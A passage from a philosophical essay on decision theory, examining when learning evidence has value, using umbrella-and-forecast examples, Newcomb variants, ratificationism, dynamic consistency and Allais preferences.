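Given rain and the forecast, tea is worth 1 for the drink plus 6 for the umbrella minus 6 for the bad night, which totals 1. If she sleeps well, she gets 1 for the drink and then gets wet. The forecast is still just as useful, because without it she would have had the bad night and got wet as well. Yet value rigidity holds for both drinks given rain, whatever the probability of a bad night.

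The last two rows give the objection less support. In dry weather she does what she would have done without the forecast, so no gain offsets the bad night, and the equation fails by 3.

To state this generally, let gᵢ be the amount by which learning the answer Eᵢ improves her later choice when Eᵢ is true, and let ℓᵢ be the loss that comes with learning it. The earlier decomposition then becomes

U(a | Eᵢ) − U(a | Eᵢ ∧ Lᵢ) = (1 − k) · (ℓᵢ − gᵢ).

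If k is below 1, value rigidity holds for an answer exactly when its loss equals its gain. It then holds for rain, where both are 6, but not for dry weather, where the gain is 0 and the loss is still 6.

The agent doesn't know in advance which answer she will receive, and an argument for conditionalization has to cover all of them. A defender therefore can't require the condition only for the answer the agent actually receives. The loss must exactly equal the value of any answer that would improve the agent's choice, and it must be zero for any answer that would leave her choice unchanged.

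The following case meets this demand. Suppose the agent has a leaking roof and, if she hears the forecast, hears it at bedtime. News of rain keeps her awake with worry, which lowers her utility by 6, and news of dry weather doesn't disturb her. Tea is then worth 1 given rain and 11 given dry weather, whether or not she has heard the forecast. Value rigidity holds for both drinks and both answers, yet she can still use the forecast to decide when to take the umbrella. So the objection is correct as a point of logic, because the condition doesn't entail that the information is useless.

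The price is that hearing the forecast can't leave her better off on balance. If each loss equals the corresponding gain, then the expected loss equals the expected gain:

Σ p(Eᵢ) · ℓᵢ = Σ p(Eᵢ) · gᵢ = G,

where G is the value of the information for the later decision. Here, the forecast is worth 1.8 for the umbrella decision, and the worry costs 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If someone offered to tell her the forecast at bedtime, she would have no reason to prefer hearing it.

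### Changing the stakes and the options

The balance in the roof case is also delicate. Suppose the weather matters twice as much to her, so that an umbrella makes a difference of 12 in the rain, while a sleepless night still costs 6. Given rain, tea is now worth 7 if she has heard the forecast and 1 if she hasn't. With an even chance of hearing it, tea is worth 4 given rain alone, so the equation fails by 3. A much smaller change is enough. If the umbrella has a small hole and is worth 5.9 in the rain, the equation fails by 0.05. (Doubling all of her utilities, including the cost of the night, would change nothing, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.)

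Uncertainty about the loss doesn't make the balance any easier to achieve. If she doesn't know how badly the worry will affect her, the expected loss still has to be exactly 6.

Some arrangements would preserve the balance when the stakes change. Suppose a seller of forecasts knows the agent's utilities and charges her exactly what each forecast is worth to her, which is 6 for news of rain and nothing for news of dry weather. If the weather comes to matter twice as much to her, he doubles his price. The balance is then not a coincidence, but it holds only because the seller takes the whole gain.

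The condition must also hold for every available act. Both drinks leave the agent free to use the forecast tomorrow, so its benefit can offset the loss that comes with it. Suppose that at breakfast she can also lend her umbrella to a neighbour for the week, a favour worth 2 to her. If she lends it, the forecast can no longer help her, but news of rain will still keep her awake. Given rain, lending the umbrella is worth 2 if she doesn't hear the forecast and −4 if she does, an average of −1. Value rigidity therefore fails for this act by 3.

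This partly restores the original argument. Lending the umbrella settles in advance what she will do tomorrow, so the forecast brings no gain if she lends it. Value rigidity can then hold for acts like this only if learning brings no loss either. But without a loss, value rigidity holds for the drinks only if learning brings no gain there. So if the loss is the same whichever act she chooses, an agent whose options include both kinds of act can satisfy the condition for all of them only if the information is useless or she is certain to get it. To avoid this result, the seller of forecasts would have to make his price depend on her act and charge her nothing after she lends the umbrella.

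Value rigidity can hold even when the agent might miss useful information, but only if a loss exactly matches the gain for each answer and each act. That would be a coincidence unless something in her situation links the loss to the gain, as the seller's pricing does.

### A failure without any use

Correlation can also make the equation fail when the information is useless. Suppose the 4 a.m. broadcast covers only the weather in Lisbon, where the agent has no plans, and let E be the proposition that it will rain in Lisbon. She will go without an umbrella at home whatever she hears about Lisbon, so tea followed by tomorrow's weather is worth 8 before we count the loss from a bad night. Given E, a bad night has an even chance, so tea is worth 5. Given that she has learned E, a bad night is certain, so tea is worth 2.

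The equation fails by 3, as in the original breakfast case, but in the opposite direction. So a failure of value rigidity doesn't imply that the information would help her, and value rigidity can hold even when the information would help.

Ahmed and Salow propose a more direct way to find out whether information is useful. They replace Good's advice to look before acting with a principle they call Conditionality, which says that a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. She needn't learn the answer herself. In one of their examples, someone programs a computer to bet according to a fact she can't observe and may never discover.

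A housemate could listen to the forecast and put an umbrella in the agent's bag if it will rain. She would then gain 1.8 in expectation without losing any sleep. The same arrangement for Lisbon would gain her nothing. Delegating in this way separates how useful the answer is from whatever else happens to come with learning it.

### Correlation and causation

In the first version of the umbrella example, a bad night causes the agent to learn that it will rain, while in the version with the leaking roof, learning that it will rain causes the bad night. Value rigidity doesn't distinguish between the two versions, because tea has the same three values given rain in both.

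Causal decision theorists, like evidential ones, should count the loss here even if learning doesn't cause it. The two theories disagree about how to treat the evidence that an act provides, but the agent's acts here are the drinks, and L is part of what she supposes when she evaluates them. On either theory, supposing that she has heard the four o'clock forecast makes her certain of a bad night, so the equation holds given rain.

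The theories come apart when the agent can choose whether to learn. Suppose she can set a timer this evening that will switch the radio on at four, just long enough for her to hear the forecast and at no cost in sleep, and that she will hear nothing otherwise. People who expect to sleep badly are more likely to set the timer. Her credence in a bad night is 0.7 given that she sets it and 0.2 given that she doesn't. With the forecast, tomorrow's weather is worth 8.8 to her, and without it 7. An evidential theorist calculates

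- setting the timer: 8.8 − 0.7 × 6 = 4.6
- leaving it off: 7 − 0.2 × 6 = 5.8

and leaves it off. A causal theorist points out that the timer can't affect how she sleeps. Whatever credence she has in a bad night, it lowers both options by the same amount, so setting the timer is better by 1.8.

The two theories would agree about the leaking roof. Hearing news of rain causes the worry that follows, so the expected loss of 1.8 counts against hearing it under both theories, and the agent is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the general contrast as efficacy versus auspiciousness. On the causal view, a good decision aims at a good outcome, and signs of a good outcome have no weight of their own.

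The bad night is an exception to the same entry's claim that causation entails correlation. Given rain, hearing the forecast makes the agent's day better by 6, but her utility is no higher when she hears it than when she doesn't, because she hears it only on bad nights. Researchers who infer causes from statistical data often assume that effects don't cancel out like this, an assumption known as faithfulness. They usually defend it by saying that an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, which is also the main reply to counter-balancing.

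### When looking is a symptom

Setting the timer is a symptomatic act because it is a sign of a bad night but doesn't cause one. Here the causal theorist accepts free information that the evidential theorist refuses. *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher 1990) shows that a causal theorist can also refuse free information, when having looked at it influences what she will choose next.

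Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives a simplified version of one of Maher's cases. Professor Finkelstein has put a coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent can bet that the coin in the black box lies heads up, which is worth 1 if she wins and −2 if she loses. She may first look in the white box. Finkelstein has tried to predict whether she will, and if he expected her to look, he left the coin in the black box heads up. Her credence that it is heads up is 0.6 given that she looks. Dividing that credence according to what she might see gives the following table:

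| Given that she looks | Black box: heads | Black box: tails |
|---|---|---|
| White box: heads | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| White box: tails | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If she sees heads, her credence in heads in the black box rises to 0.8, and the bet is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If she sees tails, it falls to 0.4, the bet is worth −0.8, and she declines. Looking therefore leads her to bet in two thirds of the cases where she would win and in a quarter of those where she would lose. If r is the credence in heads that we use to evaluate the plan, looking is worth

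r · (2/3) · 1 − (1 − r) · (1/4) · 2 = (7r − 3) / 6.

If she doesn't look, she won't bet, and not betting is worth 0. An evidential theorist evaluates looking with r = 0.6, her credence given that she looks, and gets 0.2. A causal theorist uses her present credence, since looking can't turn the coin over. At r = 0.5, looking is worth about 0.083, so she should look. But if r is below 3/7, the causal theorist advises her not to look.

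In Schwarz's case of the black and white boxes, which he calls Rain in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the agent learns nothing about the boxes by checking the weather. But once she has looked, she concludes that the predictor foresaw that she would look, and she takes the black box instead of the white one.

Suppose the predictor is almost infallible, and let E be the proposition that it is raining. By the causal calculation, the black box is worth $0.50 given E but almost $1 given that she has looked and learned E. The white box's value falls from $1 to almost nothing. Value rigidity fails for both boxes and their ranking reverses, although no decision she faces depends on the weather. An evidential theorist would also refuse to look, because not looking is a sign that $2 is available and looking is a sign that only $1 is.

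Schwarz classifies Rain as a violation of his condition (i), which for a causal theorist means that the probabilities of the answers depend causally on what the agent does. The classification makes sense if her evidence is that it is raining and that she has looked. Her choice affects whether that proposition is true, even though looking out of the window doesn't affect the weather.

Maher also proves that causal decision theory never advises against a free observation if the agent can control her future choices. In the Rain case, she could look out of the window and hold herself to taking the white box. By her present credences, this plan is worth $1, the same as not looking. Looking is harmful only because she expects to act on her later opinion, which she now thinks will lead her to the wrong box.

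### Ratificationism

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz looks for a theory that doesn't forbid free information even when the agent lacks that control. He uses principled ratificationism, which adds a test to causal decision theory. To apply it, we suppose the agent has decided on an act and revise her credences about the states accordingly. If some alternative then has a higher causal expected utility, the act is nonratifiable, and she may not choose it.

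He proves that looking always passes this test, assuming that the agent's credences satisfy Reflection, that looking doesn't change the utilities of the later acts, and that those later acts are no evidence about the states. He applies Good's theorem to the credences she has after taking account of her decision to look. By those credences, letting her choice depend on what she sees is at least as good as any single choice she could have made without looking. In the Finkelstein case, looking is worth 0.2 on the supposition that she looks, and not looking is worth 0.

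He also claims that not looking can fail the test, which would make looking the only permissible option. His example assumes that the agent's credence in heads is 0.5 overall, 0.6 given that she looks, and 0.5 given that she doesn't. These figures are inconsistent, because if looking raises the probability of heads, not looking must lower it. If she is equally likely to look or not, it falls to 0.4. With r = 0.4, looking is worth about −0.03 on the supposition that she doesn't look. Not looking then passes the test, so the theory permits both options.

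With the corrected figures, her overall credence in heads depends on how likely she thinks she is to look, and it is below 3/7 if that probability is below 1/7. So according to causal decision theory, she should not look if she is already confident that she won't, and she should look if she thinks it reasonably likely that she will. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives a different example of refusal, in which Finkelstein is 90% reliable, but he keeps the posterior credences of 0.8 and 0.4. These average to 0.6 when they should average to 0.9, so the figure he derives from them is unreliable.

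The proof that looking is always ratifiable doesn't rely on the inconsistent assumption, so it still holds. But it shows only that the agent may look. In the Rain case, looking is ratifiable and gets her about $1, but not looking is also ratifiable and gets her about $2.

Ratificationism also has problems, as Dziurosz-Serafinowicz acknowledges. In a case by Andy Egan, someone can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. She is confident that she isn't one, but also that only a psychopath would press it. If she decides to press, she should expect to die, so not pressing looks better. But once she decides not to press, she can be confident that she isn't a psychopath, so pressing looks better. Neither act is ratifiable, so neither is permissible under the theory, although not pressing seems more sensible.

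### When looking predicts the answer

In the bad-night case, the loss accompanies learning a given answer. Looking can also be evidence that the worse answer is true. This happens in Newcomb Revelation, Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is offered a look into the opaque box before she chooses. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees.

Suppose an evidential theorist is convinced that she will refuse to look and take only the opaque box, and so is almost certain that it holds the million. Schwarz shows that if we calculate the value of looking with her present credences, we get nearly $1,001,000, because she will probably see the million and take both boxes. That figure can't be right by evidential standards, since looking is a strong sign that the box is empty and that she will leave with $1,000. Refusing is worth nearly $1,000,000, so she refuses.

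Whichever answer is true, she does better if she learns it. If the box is full, she gets $1,001,000 if she has looked and $1,000,000 if she hasn't. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 if she has looked and nothing if she hasn't. An act she performs beforehand is therefore worth more given both the answer and that she has learned it than given the answer alone, provided she might not look. Value rigidity fails for that act in the direction that usually indicates useful information, yet according to evidential decision theory she should not look. Looking is evidence that the box is empty, but the equation leaves this out because it supposes the same answer on both sides. A causal theorist, who would take both boxes either way, has nothing to gain or lose by looking.

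Schwarz has another case, Middle Knowledge, in which the agent's uninformed choice is correlated with success. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone else has seen where the money is and offers the agent a note naming the box. She is 90% confident that the note is correct. If she doesn't read it, she will pick the right box and get $1. If she reads it, she will follow it, and can expect only $0.90.

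The note is good evidence about where the money is, but acting on it is worse than acting without it. By the causal calculation, she may well value each box at only $0.50 beforehand, because she doesn't know which one she would pick. But she knows that she would get $1 from whichever box she picked. The usual proof of Good's theorem equates the value of choosing without information with the value of the best single act, and Schwarz points out that a causal theorist can't always equate the two.

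### Opponents who know that one knows

In games, the loss often comes from another player's response. George Akerlof's account of the used-car market is the classic example. A dealer knows which of his cars are bad, and buyers know that he knows. They won't pay the price of a good car for fear of getting a bad one, so the dealer can't sell his good cars for what they are worth. He can solve the problem by certifying the cars and offering a warranty, which gives buyers some of his information. Wheeler points out in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that making the dealer as ignorant as his customers would also solve it.

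Wheeler illustrates this with a game from Martin Osborne's textbook. The game has two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and Player 2 chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell of the table gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's, where ε is between 0 and 1/2.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
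| State 2, Top | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, Left is Player 2's best choice. Against Bottom, Left is worth 2, while Middle and Right are each worth 3 in one state and 0 in the other, an average of 1.5. Against Top, Left is worth 2ε, while Middle and Right each average 1.5ε. Player 1 can work this out and chooses Bottom, so both players get 2.

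Now suppose that Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows that she has. Whatever Player 1 does, Right is better for her than Left in state 1, and Middle is better than Left in state 2. Player 1 expects her to choose this way, which would give him 0 if he chose Bottom, so he chooses Top and gets 1. Player 2 gets 3ε, which is at most 1.5 and less than she got without knowing the state.

She loses because Player 1 knows that she is informed and changes his move. If she learned the state in secret, he would still choose Bottom and she would get 3 instead of 2. The loss is therefore an effect of her accepting the information openly, so causal and evidential theorists both count it. If Player 1 had instead moved earlier, based on a prediction that she would accept, the loss would only be correlated with her acceptance, and the two theories could disagree again.

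Osborne holds that more information can never harm someone in a single-person decision, because she is free to ignore it. In the game, Player 2's freedom to ignore what she knows doesn't help her unless Player 1 believes she will ignore it. She might promise to choose Left, but once he chose Bottom she would do better by breaking the promise. Wheeler denies that information can do harm only in games, and argues that it can also have negative value for a single agent who has a range of probabilities for an event instead of one precise credence.

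Player 2 gets 2 without the information and 3ε with it, so the two are equal only if ε is 2/3, which is outside the range that Wheeler allows. Each player would still reason the same way at that value. If ε were 2/3, and Player 2 had a drink before the game and might be openly told the state before she plays, value rigidity would hold for the drink in both states but still fail for her moves in the game. In state 1, Right is worth 3 if she is uninformed and Player 1 chooses Bottom, but only 2 if he knows that she has learned the state.

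## Weaker conditions that leave room for useful information

An argument from plans to actions requires the best plan for E to be a good one in the worlds where the agent carries it out. Whether it is good there depends only on how her acts rank, but value rigidity also fixes how much each act is worth. Weaker conditions might therefore be enough, and they might allow information to be useful. Writers on dynamic choice, the study of sequences of decisions, have discussed some of these conditions in other settings. However, the comparison with value rigidity and the umbrella calculations and formulas that support it have no known published source.

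### A common shift

In the breakfast case, tea is worth 4 and coffee 3 given rain, and they are worth 7 and 6 given rain and the forecast. Value rigidity fails for both drinks, but tea stays 1 ahead of coffee. We can allow for such cases by letting the utility of all available acts change by the same amount s:

U(a | E ∧ L) = U(a | E) + s for every available act a.

Value rigidity is the special case where the shift s is 0. The shift can differ from one piece of evidence to another; here it is 3 for rain and 0 for dry weather. It can also be negative, as it was when the agent heard about the rain in Lisbon only because she was having a bad night. So a correlated loss no longer has to match a gain exactly, as long as the loss is the same for every act.

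The step from plan to action still works. If a is at least as good as b given E, adding s to both sides shows that a is at least as good as b given E and L. The argument now also covers an agent with later choices. Given rain, a bet at breakfast that costs x and returns 1 if it rains is worth 1 − x more than no bet, whether or not the agent has seen the forecast.

But the condition constrains credences just as strictly as value rigidity does. Suppose her last decision is whether to take a bet on H at price x. Betting is worth p(H | E) − x more than declining given E, and p(H | E ∧ L) − x more given E and L. A common shift leaves the difference between betting and declining unchanged, so p(H | E) must equal p(H | E ∧ L). If H is L itself, she must again be certain to learn E whenever it is true. So allowing a common shift makes room for useful information, but it doesn't extend the argument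 to opaque evidence.

A common shift is also a special case. It occurs if today's act and tomorrow's act contribute separately to utility, today's act doesn't change tomorrow's options, and the probability k of learning E is the same whatever she does today. If learning E improves tomorrow's choice by g, the utility of every act today shifts by (1 − k) · g. In the drinks example, this is 0.5 × 6 = 3.

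Suppose instead that she drinks her coffee at a café where a screen often shows the forecast, so that k is 0.9 for coffee and still 0.5 for tea. Given rain, coffee is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and tea is worth 4. Given rain and the forecast, tea is worth 7 and coffee 6. The café was attractive because she might find out about the rain there, but that advantage disappears if she finds out anyway.

### Keeping the best act best

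An even weaker condition requires only that whichever act is best given E also be best given E and L. The utilities of the acts could then shift by different amounts, and the acts below the best one could change order. This condition seems to be enough for an argument about what the agent should choose, but the café case violates it too, and so does a simple purchase.

Suppose the agent has no umbrella. She must either buy one today, at a cost of 4, or rest at home and go without. She has a 50% chance of hearing the accurate forecast before the shop closes. If she misses it, she will hear nothing more before tomorrow. As before, carrying an umbrella in the rain is worth 6 and having none is worth 0.

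| | Given rain | Given rain and the forecast | Given rain without the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she buys the umbrella and has heard that it will rain, she will carry it tomorrow and get 6 − 4 = 2. If she buys it and has heard nothing, her credence in rain will still be 0.3, which is too low for her to carry it, so she will get wet and have spent 4 for nothing. Buying is therefore worth −1 on average given rain, so the best plan for rain is to rest. But if she has learned that it will rain, she should buy.

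The conflict depends on the umbrella's price, c. Buying is worth 6k − c given rain and 6 − c given rain and the forecast, so she should buy on both suppositions if c is below 6k and on neither if c is above 6. Between these prices, she should buy on the second supposition but not on the first. With k at 0.5, this range runs from 3 to 6, and it shrinks to nothing as k approaches 1. The common shift fails at every price as long as k is below 1, because learning of the rain makes buying more valuable but doesn't change the value of resting.

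An act that leads another by d given E loses its lead if the other act's shift exceeds its own by more than d. Resting leads buying by 1, but buying gains 3 and resting gains 0, so buying overtakes it. Rankings can change in this way when today's act determines whether the agent can use the information. The forecast helps her only if she has an umbrella, and she has one only if she buys it. Choosing between tea and coffee didn't affect whether she could use the information, so tea stayed ahead.

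The figure of −1 comes from weighting the rainy worlds by her credence given rain alone, as Zendejas Medina's ranking of plans does. Evidential decision theory might give a different result. If she expects to buy only after hearing that it will rain, buying is evidence that she has heard it. Her k for buying is then close to 1, so buying is worth nearly 2 given rain and the conflict disappears.

Whether the condition holds can also depend on an irrelevant option. Suppose a neighbour offers her a lift, which is worth 5 in the rain whatever she knows. The lift is best both given rain alone and given rain and the forecast, so the condition now holds. But buying and resting still swap ranks below it, and if the neighbour's car breaks down, the original problem returns. Zendejas Medina suggests in a footnote that a more careful version of his own requirement would compare acts in pairs. An agent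 who preferred planning one act for E to planning another would have to prefer the first act to the second after learning E, even if neither was the best available. This would rule out the hidden reversal, but it is a stronger requirement than keeping the best act best.

### Dynamic consistency

Decision theorists discuss a similar requirement called dynamic consistency. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, represent a series of decisions as a tree in which the agent chooses some branches and others depend on what nature reveals. The agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever she finds a plan acceptable and follows it to a later point, she still finds the rest of it acceptable. An agent who expects to abandon plan A for plan B may pay a fee to commit herself to A, which leaves her worse off than if her preferences had been stable.

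The requirement doesn't apply in reverse, so a plan an agent initially rejects may become acceptable later. Huttegger and Rothfus allow this because some options may be impossible to compare. Suppose someone can't rank a career in law against a career in music. She can enter law now, or wait and then choose between music and a slightly worse position in law. Waiting for the worse position is a bad plan, since she could have the better one now. But if she waits, she can't rank the two options that remain, so the worse position is then acceptable.

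They also consider a stronger principle, preference stability, which requires the agent to keep her ranking of any two plans she could still be following. They present it as plausible, but their main result doesn't need it. One reason for it is that a rational agent who fails to carry out her best plan should still prefer her second-best plan to her third.

Whether an agent is dynamically consistent can depend on what counts as a plan. Huttegger and Rothfus use Jeffrey's theory, which ranks propositions, so they need to express plans as propositions. The obvious way is to read "if it rains, do a" as a material conditional, which is true whenever it doesn't rain or the agent does a. The plan to do a if it rains and b if it is dry is then equivalent to the disjunction "either it rains and she does a, or it is dry and she does b."

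Rothfus showed in 2020 that this reading makes an agent who follows Jeffrey's theory inconsistent. Suppose one plan yields 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, and another yields 1 and 11. If dry weather is 90% likely given the first plan's disjunction, and rain is 90% likely given the second's, the first plan is worth 9 and the second 2. The agent will choose the first plan, but whatever she then learns about the weather, she will want to continue with the second, because it yields 1 more in either case.

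The remedy, following Richard Bradley, is to treat the conditionals in a plan as indicative, so that the agent supposes the condition is actually true. In an example from the paper, someone with low self-esteem is considering what to do if a prestigious law firm offers her a job. If she received the offer, she would conclude that the job was less grand than she had thought, so she should plan to decline. She may still think that accepting would be good in a counterfactual situation where the firm was as good as she believes and made her an offer, but her plan has to be for a situation she may actually face.

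Two properties of indicative conditionals are enough for dynamic consistency. Writing V for desirability and → for the conditional, they are

V((E → a) ∧ (¬E → b)) = V(E → a) + V(¬E → b)

and

V(E → a) ≥ V(E → b) exactly when V(E ∧ a) ≥ V(E ∧ b).

The first property implies that the best plan contains the best conditional for each answer, since otherwise the agent could improve the plan by replacing one conditional. The second property then implies that doing a in the rain is at least as desirable as doing anything else in the rain. Subtracting V(E) from both sides gives the agent's desirabilities after she conditionalizes on E, so a is still best.

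This proof is consistent with the umbrella purchase. In these trees, each plan is conditional on everything the agent will know when she acts on it. When she reaches the shop, she may have heard that it will rain, that it will be dry, or nothing. Her best plan is to buy in the first case and rest in the others, which is worth 7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 7.3, and this plan stays best when she hears the forecast. The reversal arose because the plan for rain covers both the rainy days on which she has heard the forecast and those on which she hasn't. Dynamic consistency of this kind therefore supports plans for L, and so supports conditionalizing on having learned E. It supports plans for E only where they agree with plans for L.

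The best plan can also stop being best when the agent learns nothing new about the world. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (causal decision theory), Schwarz describes an agent who can press one button and then a second. A reliable predictor has wired the buttons in advance. If she predicted that the agent would press only the first, pressing neither pays $15 and anything else pays $12. If she predicted anything else, pressing both pays $10 and anything else pays nothing.

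Schwarz considers a version of causal decision theory on which the agent must choose the best of the ratifiable options. At the start, only pressing both buttons is ratifiable, because someone who was going to press just the first would do better by pressing neither. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes ratifiable too. Stopping pays $12 instead of $10, so she should abandon her plan. Schwarz also questions why an agent's attitude to the rest of a plan should stay fixed if starting the plan would have been irrational. He is more interested in the principle that if an agent could rationally choose a plan, she should be able to carry it out through a series of rational choices.

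### Limiting the condition to terminal decisions

The condition could apply only to terminal decisions. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz puts the same restriction on the claim that free evidence is worth waiting for. The utility of today's act can then depend on what the agent will know tomorrow. Value rigidity fails for buying the umbrella, but once she owns it, carrying it in the rain is worth 2 and leaving it at home is worth −4, whether or not she has heard the forecast.

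This restriction weakens an argument for conditionalization less than it may seem to, because the argument's conclusion is about credences, and the agent takes the same credences into every decision. Suppose we use terminal bets to show that her credence in rain must be 1 after the forecast. At the shop, she can then use her new credences in an ordinary expected utility calculation to work out correctly that she will carry the umbrella tomorrow and that buying it is worth 2. She doesn't need to consult her plan for rain, which was to rest.

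But the argument now relies on bets that she may never face, since most of her decisions have others after them. It therefore needs Lewis's reply that a hypothetical bet reveals a conflict already present in her preferences. She must also be able to imagine the bet as her last decision without changing anything else. If she assumed it was her last because she would soon die, for example, she might value the prize differently.

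The restriction also removes only the failures due to later choices. If forecasters predict heavy rain more reliably than light rain, a terminal bet on heavy rain still changes in value when the agent learns that it will rain. The crime novel still loses its suspense, even if choosing a book is the reader's last decision.

### Choosing whole strategies

The agent's options could instead be whole strategies, which settle today how she will act tomorrow. In the purchase case, buying the umbrella and carrying it whatever happens is worth 2 given rain, with or without the forecast, and resting is worth 0. Buying is then the best plan for rain both before and after she learns that it will rain.

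This repair has a drawback, which is easier to see in the breakfast case, where she already has an umbrella. The table gives the value of four strategies that begin with tea. In the last one, her housemate puts the umbrella in her bag if it will rain.

| Strategy for tomorrow | Given rain | Given rain and the forecast | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the umbrella | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Always take it | 7 | 7 | 7.7 |
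| Take it only if she hears of rain | 4 | 7 | 8.9 |
| Have it only if it will rain | 7 | 7 | 9.8 |

As before, the two fixed strategies satisfy value rigidity but make no use of the forecast, while the strategy that responds to the forecast violates it. A common shift doesn't help, because the responsive strategy gains 3 given rain and the others gain nothing. The last strategy, which responds to the rain itself, gives her the full gain of 1.8 and still satisfies value rigidity, because what she hears makes no difference to whether she has the umbrella.

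A strategy also requires control over later acts, which the agent may lack. If she buys an umbrella today and then hears no forecast, she will want to leave it at home tomorrow, even if she decided at the shop to take it. Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that an agent should treat her future acts like someone else's unless she can control them now. He illustrates this with Newcomb Insurance, a case that Arif Ahmed uses against causal decision theory.

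The agent first takes either only an opaque box or both that box and an empty transparent one. The opaque box contains $100 if a highly reliable predictor predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before she sees inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

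| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Considered as strategies, both rows with a bet on "right" do worse than another row whatever the prediction was. The fourth row beats the first, and the second beats the third. But when the agent bets, she is almost certain that the prediction was right, so she should bet on that. Schwarz points out that the fourth row differs from the first in both choices. The agent can't place the bet while choosing boxes or change her boxes while betting, so the better strategy is not an option at either time.

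Being able to choose a strategy can even make her worse off. In a variant with a fair coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, Schwarz shows that the only strategy she could rationally choose is to let the coin decide between the boxes and bet on "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If she makes the choices separately, then on his preferred theory she should take one box and bet on "right", for an expected $125. She does better with separate choices because she can rationally intend to take one box, and the predictor fills the box for people who intend that.

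### Making an act depend on the answer

The housemate's strategy follows Conditionality, Ahmed and Salow's advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. They state it precisely by starting with a menu of acts and forming a larger menu from all the ways the choice could depend on the answer. For the umbrella and the question whether it will rain, the larger menu has the same four plans she had in Good's theorem, but with the rain itself in place of the forecast.

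This menu contains the original acts, because having the umbrella whatever the weather is the same as taking it. Adding options to a menu can't make its best option worse, so choosing from the larger menu is at least as good. The proof requires only that the agent's preferences have a consistent order, so that numbers can represent them. She doesn't have to learn anything or maximize expected utility.

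The possible answers must form a partition because an act that depends on overlapping or incomplete conditions is not well defined. This requirement has nothing to do with how people learn. Ahmed and Salow give the example of someone who decides to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive. This plan gives contradictory instructions for a Toyota Land Cruiser and none for a Citroën 2CV.

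Good's advice follows from Conditionality if we add two premises. The first is that every observation completely answers some question the agent could have specified beforehand. The second, called Equivalence, is that choosing after learning the answer has the same result as choosing in advance how to act on each possible answer. The unmarked clock is a counterexample to the first premise, because a glance at it can yield overlapping pieces of evidence. Equivalence fails for people with a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described.

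A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and four gambles pay the following amounts in millions of dollars:

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but prefer the certain million of gamble 4 to gamble 3. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the two pairs differ only in what they pay on numbers above 11, and on those numbers both gambles in a pair pay the same. Suppose someone with these preferences can find out whether the number is above 11 before she chooses. If the number is 11 or lower, gamble 3 pays the same as gamble 1, and gamble 4 the same as gamble 2, so she must treat the pairs alike. In at least one of the two choices, she will then be willing to take a gamble that she rejected in advance. She therefore has reason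 not to look, although she would lose nothing by deciding in advance which gamble to take for each answer.

Ahmed and Salow say in a footnote that Equivalence holds if the agent's preferences meet three conditions. They must have a consistent order, they must satisfy Independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that Allais's pattern violates, and at least one of the acts she ranks highest on the supposition of an answer must still rank highest after she learns it. This last condition is close to the condition that the best act stay best, which the umbrella purchase violates when we plan for rain alone. So the proof of Good's theorem also relies on a stable link between supposing an answer and learning it, but only for the choice that follows the observation.

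Ye keeps the advice to gather evidence but limits it to agents who are certain they will follow the plan that was best in advance. For such an agent, more evidence is never worse, because it never reduces the range of plans available to her. Ye distinguishes plans that depend on the evidence from plans that depend on the state of the world. Following a perfect forecast amounts to taking an umbrella exactly when it rains, but no way of responding to a forecast that is only 70% reliable does. Better evidence makes more state-dependent plans available, and the housemate's strategy is the limiting case.

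Ye's principle is compatible with both opaque evidence and Allais's preferences. Someone who looks at the unmarked clock can follow a plan to decline both bets whatever she sees, so looking need not leave her worse off. Someone who planned to take the certain million can still take it after learning that the number is 11 or lower. But if she now prefers a 10/11 chance of five million, taking the million means sticking to a plan she no longer thinks best.
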